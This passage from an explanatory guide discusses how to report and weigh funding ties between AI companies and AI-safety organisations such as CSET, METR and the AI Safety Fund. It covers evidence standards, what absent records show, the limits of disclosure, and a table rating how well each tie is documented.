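AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024) reposts a plan to put company experts on the fund's advisory committee. That plan gave the companies a way to influence who received grants, but nobody has shown that they chose CSET. It is accurate to write that "a fund that AI companies helped pay for gave CSET at least $200,000," but the evidence does not yet support writing that "AI companies chose to fund CSET."

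The Frontier Model Forum now runs the fund itself, so a writer who still quotes its 2024 reference to an "independent administrator" would understate the Forum's control. A donor's influence can change without any new payment, so the record should include who ran the fund when it made each grant.

### When a missing name is evidence

When a name is missing from a record, it helps to ask whether it would have appeared if the tie existed. Good Ventures' tax filing does not name private investments, so Anthropic's absence from it does not show whether Good Ventures invested in the company.

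By contrast, a company missing from a super PAC's complete filings very probably gave it nothing directly. Voluntary lists fall between these extremes. For example, a company missing from Epoch AI's page may have given less than $70,000 or nothing.

Missing evidence can also lead people to clear a recipient too quickly. "There is no record that Google saw the report before publication" offers little reassurance if nobody has published the contract or asked. A more useful sentence would be "Neither Google nor the evaluator would say whether Google saw the report before publication", provided the reporter asked them both.

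### Why a disclosed tie can still be a problem

Disclosing a funding tie does not settle whether the arrangement is sound, though some defenders treat it as if it did. For example, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

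Universities and research institutes treat disclosure as a first step. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* requires researchers to disclose certain financial interests so that the university can decide whether a conflict exists. MIT can often find a way to let the research continue, but it recognises that some conflicts have to end.

The US rules for federally funded health research follow similar steps. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) sets out how RAND identifies, reviews and manages its investigators' financial conflicts. If a researcher owns shares in a drug company, for instance, an institution might ask the researcher to sell them or let someone else analyse the trial. Disclosing the shares would still leave the researcher owning them and analysing the trial.

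A report on an AI evaluator's disclosed tie should therefore cover what happened next. METR, for example, disclosed the social ties that Gyges criticises, but readers would learn more from knowing whether it kept the employees involved off particular assessments. Disclosure alone only warns readers about a tie, so the report should also describe any safeguard, with a sentence such as "METR disclosed the relationship and assigned the review to someone else."

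It would also be wrong to treat disclosure as an admission of capture. An organisation that discloses ten ties may have fewer in total than another that discloses none, and if critics attack only the organisations that disclose, others will have a reason to disclose less.

### Four ties and the level each record reaches

Each level applies to a particular tie, not to the whole organisation. CSET's record reaches level 2 for Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of CSET's funding for years, but only level 1 for AI companies. The table covers support from developers, including non-cash support.

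| Tie | Highest level supported | Evidence for that level | Evidence needed for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers' donations to the AI Safety Fund | 1 | The Frontier Model Forum names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as donors | How much each company gave, compared with the philanthropic donors |
| AI companies' donations to CSET | 1 | CSET lists Google.org, Microsoft and others by tier | The exact gifts, and their share of CSET's current budget |
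| Anthropic's model access and free tokens for METR | 2 | METR cannot examine Anthropic's internal models without the company's permission | A finding that METR changed, delayed or dropped to keep its access |
| Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action | 2, probably | Anthropic's gifts made up as much as 40% of what the group had raised by July 2026 | A position that the group changed to suit Anthropic |
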